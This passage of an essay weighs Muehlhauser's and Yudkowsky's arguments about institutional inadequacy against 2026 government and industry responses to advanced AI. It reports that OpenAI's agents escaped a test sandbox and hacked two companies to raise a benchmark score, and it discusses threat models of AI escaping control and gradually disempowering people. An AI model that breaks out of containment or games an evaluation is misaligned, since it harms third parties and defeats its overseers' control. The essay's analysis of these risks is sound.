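Holden Karnofsky replied that people often say foolish things about a subject until it gains some credibility and attracts better thinkers. He also expected powerful people to listen once they were told that a technology had military implications. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested that everyone might take the problem seriously once AI looked imminent. Yudkowsky doubted that a president would still act on a letter like the one Einstein sent Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. He did not expect a series of gradually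 worsening AI disasters before the big one, and said he would be much more optimistic if he did.

By 2017 Yudkowsky had a fuller explanation for why people kept quiet. He argued that politicians avoid any subject that journalists would treat as a blunder, and that journalists judge this partly by what politicians avoid. AI researchers often told him that they worried about AGI but did not dare say so in public. In his account, a careful essay by Stephen Hawking failed to break the silence in 2014, but Elon Musk's offhand remark about "summoning the demon" succeeded. This is plausible, but Musk also spoke later than Hawking, when the subject was already more familiar.

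In "There's No Fire Alarm for AGI", also from 2017, Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works largely by making it socially acceptable to leave the building, and that no event would do the same for AGI. In "AGI Ruin" (2022), he argued that the leading developer could only delay the danger by holding back, because others would reach the same capability within a few years. Muehlhauser had made much the same point about less wise teams.

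### How the book differs from the post

There is no evidence that either text influenced the other. The only work by Yudkowsky on Muehlhauser's reading list is a 2008 paper on biases, and Yudkowsky does not mention Muehlhauser's post in the chapters that set out his theory. Their shared background is enough to explain the resemblance, since the two men had been colleagues and both quoted "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

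Yudkowsky asked how much work success would take rather than whether it was possible, and Muehlhauser made a similar point with his short basketball player. Unlike Muehlhauser, though, Yudkowsky mainly asked when an individual can do better than the system, although *Inadequate Equilibria* is also partly about where society will be effective. He thought a person might substantially improve on civilization's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, but could fairly often pick the right side in a dispute between experts.

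Eliezer Yudkowsky's wife had winter depression that did not respond to the standard light box, so he hung more than 100 bright bulbs around their apartment, which seemed mostly to cure it. He could do this without convincing a medical journal or a regulator. Individuals can't protect their own households from AGI in this way, so the most hopeful advice in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* is of little use for Muehlhauser's problem.

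### Objections

Someone using this method can find failure wherever they look. Yudkowsky warned of this himself, writing that "Find one thing to deride, conclude inadequacy" is not a good rule. His three causes are so broad that one of them will fit almost anything. He even put cognitive bias under the information problem, which he called a sleight of hand.

His remedy was to test each explanation and bet on it. For example, some parents drove for hours every month to buy the fish-oil formula in Boston to save their babies, which is evidence against the explanation that babies were dying because their parents did not care. He once bet $25 that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, partly because he had read attacks on string theory. He lost, and afterwards trusted physicists more.

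That is a good habit, but it did not catch everything. Yudkowsky imported an anti-dandruff shampoo from Thailand and wrote that the United States sold only a weaker version, but American doctors could prescribe the stronger one. He also had to give up his favorite example of medical failure, deadly infections from intravenous lines, because hospitals had begun to adopt simple precautions and infections had fallen by 43 percent.

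How competent a society looks also depends on what it is compared with. In the book, a visitor from a much wiser world is appalled by ours, but any real society would look bad beside a sufficiently wise imaginary one. An independent central bank will sometimes ignore good advice, and that may be an acceptable drawback of keeping politicians away from the money supply. Yudkowsky's definition avoids this problem if applied strictly, because it requires a known remedy at a stated cost. But nobody knew of a remedy for the AGI control problem, so one could say that society was spending too little on the search, but not that it was leaving an obvious solution unused.

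Others think outsiders should defer more. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky quoted the software developer Hal Finney, who followed majority opinion on most questions unless he had very good reasons not to. The argument is that if two people disagree, each can take the other's view as a sign of poor judgment, so the disagreement alone favors neither. Gregory Lewis's "In Defence of Epistemic Modesty" (2017) defends a related position, that one's own impression counts as just one opinion among those of equally able people.

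Yudkowsky replied that trust should depend on how an institution works. He would defer completely to the market on Microsoft's share price, since traders get quick feedback and earn fortunes by correcting errors. The Bank of Japan had neither quick feedback nor that incentive. This seems right, but it also counts against confident pessimism about AGI, because nobody, including Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, had any feedback on how civilization handles AGI. Yudkowsky's own record was mixed. He had lost money to a friend who bet that AI would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected.

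### What the theory implies about organ donors

For opt-out organ donation in 2014, the theory leads to a more hopeful answer than Muehlhauser's. Patients waiting for organs have little power over legislation, so most of the people who decide don't stand to benefit. But a parliament can change the donor rule without waiting for other countries or for millions of people to switch together. That makes the failure easier to fix, and a few determined legislators might do it, as they did in Britain.

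The toy model may also explain why Britain chose a new donation law and neglected useful hospital improvements of the kind Spain had made. Suppose politicians look for visible credit at low cost, as the funders in the model look for prestige. A new law offers plenty of credit, while hospital improvements cost more and attract less attention.

This explanation comes after the fact, and a theorist could have explained the opposite result just as well. Nobody would have learned from the theory that the opt-out rule does little by itself. Yudkowsky's method can suggest why people don't use a good remedy, but somebody still has to find out whether the remedy is good.

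## Have institutions responded to advanced AI as the optimists expected?

In 2013, a year before his post, Muehlhauser set out the case for the other side. His "argument for hope" concerns elites, his word for the world's leading decision-makers in government and business. He credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman, who did not necessarily endorse the details. Muehlhauser did not endorse it himself. It has three premises:

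1. Visible signals will probably come before human-level AI.
2. Elites who see such signals will probably take safety measures.
3. Those measures will be enough.

As evidence that there would be warning signs before advanced AI arrived, Muehlhauser noted that AI had mostly improved smoothly in fields such as speech and games. He expected elites to act because they had acted on the risk from asteroids, and because selfish people have more reason to prevent an AI disaster than to prevent climate change. His arguments that their response would be enough were more speculative. Leaders might find the best experts through simple markers such as Nobel prizes, and early AIs might help make later ones safe.

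Muehlhauser doubted all three premises of the optimists' argument. He put the chance of AI arriving without visible signals above 10 percent, thought that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and expected their safety measures to fall short. The argument works only if all three premises hold, so someone who gives each an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument only a 51 percent chance.

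Muehlhauser then collected other people's forecasts in *Elites and AI*, also from 2013. Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI safety researcher, expected that it would become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that human-level AI was coming, and that governments would grow more concerned as this became clearer. He also expected each control problem to follow a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes, and businesses to want to solve each problem because an AI they can't control is of little use to them. The cryptographer Wei Dai thought that even steady progress would probably end with some AI escaping human control. He thought elites might rush at the last minute to slow AI down and research ways to control it, but probably too late.

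The collection also contains a disagreement about self-interest. Anna Salamon, then a MIRI researcher, pointed out that somebody would have profited if Germany had won the war with an atomic bomb, whereas nobody profits if AI kills everyone. The economist James Miller in effect replied to this kind of hope with an analogy about a racehorse whose defeat would end the world. A gambler should bet everything on her, because if she loses, the lost money won't matter. Investors in a dangerous AI company are in much the same position. But Miller's gambler can't affect the race, so the argument fits small shareholders better than the heads of AI companies, whose decisions change the odds.

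### The signals came

The premise about signals has largely held. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. In May, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had already called Anthropic's Mythos model a wake-up call. Hardin's *White House working group on AI* (2026) presented the institute's statement the day after the *New York Times* reported that the White House might set up a group to oversee testing of powerful models before release.

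This is better than Yudkowsky expected in 2013, because the July escape was the sort of early failure that people can survive and learn from.

But outsiders see only some of the signals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. People also disagree about what the signals mean. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, treated the alarm in September as a political ploy. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that he suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of an Anthropic researcher that set off the new push for reform. The argument for hope does not include a step in which elites agree that a signal is real.

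### What governments and companies did

The European Union legislated early, and its AI Act came into force in August 2024. Duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to start two years later. In July 2026 an amendment postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act has separate rules for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, so the delay matters less for AGI than it might seem. OpenAI reported the July escape to the EU's AI Office as well as to the public, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. That article's full title adds "If We're Lucky", so the law may not deserve all the credit for OpenAI's disclosure.

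In the United States, the states moved first. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei listed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic had supported, and argued that it was time for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests aircraft. The legislators who led the writing of what they called the three strongest state laws on advanced AI seem to have agreed that their laws were not enough. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, they called the recent incidents a "warning shot" and asked the AI companies to slow down together, which the legislators could not themselves require. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

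Mandatory testing might not have much force either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, would evaluate every leading model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish its evaluations on time.

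In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including some senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the signatories wanted to be able to slow down, but did not ask for a pause. Their reason was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

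In September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

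At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without restraint, and control over the general pace of development. One speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. The government could also block dangerous training or releases. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

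Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen report that he argued large AI companies can absorb the fixed cost of compliance, while the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. That would be a strong objection to a law that treated all models alike, but much of it would not apply to a law that covered only models above some high level of capability. Safety advocates worry about small models too, though, because anyone can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

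In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had raised a different worry about Amodei's earlier proposal. He agreed with Amodei about the commercial race but doubted that the industry should regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. The November plan partly addresses this worry because it would move the decision to government. It doesn't address the concerns of Sacks, who distrusted the companies' motives and wanted less regulation.

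Some companies slowed down a little. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks and has let outside evaluators begin work inside the company. But VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown on September 12. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders by late October. Eleven weeks is very little time for a legislature, and England debated its organ donation law for 15 years. But Amodei thinks a company should wait only about eleven weeks before using one model to build the next.

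Governments can also act without a new law, and Trump had issued an executive order on AI by June. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei thought the order should go further and require companies to test for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

Cryptography is the optimists' best case so far. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The government had already called for a faster move to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses, and both companies brought forward their own move, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. Ma (2026) reports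 in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they are also restricting access to the research.

That was a competent response to a serious problem, but the problem was relatively easy to handle because the replacement standards already existed, few people had to keep the secret, and hardly anyone stood to lose from the fix. In those respects it resembles ozone depletion more than the AGI control problem, for which nobody has a solution ready. The response also depended on who found the weaknesses first. The companies pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs."

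So elites have taken safety measures, though mostly weak or voluntary ones. This does little to settle the disagreement between Christiano and Dai, which was about whether such efforts would work. Christiano predicted that governments and researchers would grow more worried as AI got closer, and Dai thought there might be a late scramble to slow AI down.

### Would such measures be enough?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think institutions have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting organizations to use those products well. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Where mistakes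 are dangerous, regulation and caution slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and attacks, and oppose keeping AI in a few hands, which they think would make society more fragile.

This is a good account of how slowly a hospital or a bank changes. It is less reassuring about harms that don't depend on anyone adopting AI. OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without hospitals or banks changing first, and a weakness in encryption is dangerous as soon as an attacker finds it. But replacing the weak encryption is the kind of resilience they recommend.

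MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect decisions to arise faster than institutions can make them. They estimated that the computing power available for running AI was growing 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of running it 10-fold, so the number of AI workers at a given level of ability could grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. If AI and human research effort were equal in some year, at one unit each, the total a year later would be about 26 units (25 + 1.04), 13 times the previous total. They think growth like this could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

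To show what that would mean, they imagined the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. People and parliaments would not speed up with the technology. The EU's 16-month postponement of most of its duties for high-risk AI systems would then cover as much technical change as more than 13 years at the old rate.

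MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that progress would be slower where research needs expensive or lengthy experiments, and that AI advisers could help people decide. But people would have to make some decisions before trustworthy superhuman advisers existed. They mainly disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether slow human institutions hold AI back or fail to keep up with it. Both pairs could be right about different fields, since AI might transform mathematics and hacking long before it transforms hospitals.

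Covid-19 is the best recent test of how institutions cope with a fast-moving global threat. An optimist can cite the speed of the scientific response. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020 and Britain approved a vaccine that December, although vaccines had usually taken many years. This looks like the jump in competence under necessity that Muehlhauser had wondered about. A pessimist can reply that experts had warned of a pandemic for decades, that the first American test kits were faulty, and that the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Even specialists had judged competence badly, since the 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, and both then had high death tolls. On the whole, the pandemic supports the view that institutions improvise well after a bad start,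 but that is little comfort if a bad start with AGI can't be undone.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described a danger that doesn't require a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without human work. For over a century, about 60 percent of American national income has gone to labor, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy. If AI does the work, companies need fewer employees, and governments that get their revenue from taxing AI profits have less reason to care what citizens want. Companies can then use their growing wealth to influence the laws that might have protected people. A country that tries to resist risks falling behind others that don't.

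Muehlhauser asked mainly whether elites would be able to handle AI. Kulveit and colleagues complicate his question by asking whether institutions would still have reason to handle it in everyone else's interest. Their argument is mostly theoretical, but countries that depend on oil revenue offer a rough comparison. Many of their governments rely little on taxing citizens and are unaccountable to them. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. That suggests protections can last if people establish them early, although oil never replaced Norway's workers or voters.

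In January 2024, MIRI explained that it had put policy and communications ahead of research because it thought alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its new goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. This would be much harder for governments than changing a donor rule, but public concern after the release of ChatGPT had made it seem more achievable. Muehlhauser had used civilization's incompetence as a reason for more Friendly AI research, but ten years later the same institute was relying on governments to act.

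MIRI has since tried to show what governments could do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposed terms for a deal between countries. Other MIRI work concerns verification, which would require countries to know where AI chips are and how they are being used. Rogero, who also writes for MIRI, argued in a 2026 memo that China had consistently signaled willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. Willingness to talk is weak evidence that China would accept a halt. Still, Amodei credits the White House with steps toward a US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small measure that both governments evidently considered worthwhile.

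### What Muehlhauser did next

Muehlhauser also moved toward policy, and did so earlier than MIRI. He took a research job at GiveWell in 2015, which led to a post at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where he came to lead its funding of AI governance. This fits his 2014 advice to start earlier and spend more.

Around 2021 Muehlhauser wrote that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI, a difficulty that the organ donor story left out. In April 2023 he published some candidates in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*. They include licenses for developing the most advanced models, independent testing, mandatory incident reporting, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly in an emergency. Several resemble what Amodei and others were asking for in 2026.

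Muehlhauser wrote the list to recommend policies, not to forecast whether governments would adopt them. In 2014 he had asked economists how to get policy-makers to adopt "econ 101", as though everyone already knew the remedy. But nine years later, even with a large budget for influencing AI policy, he called his own recommendations tentative.
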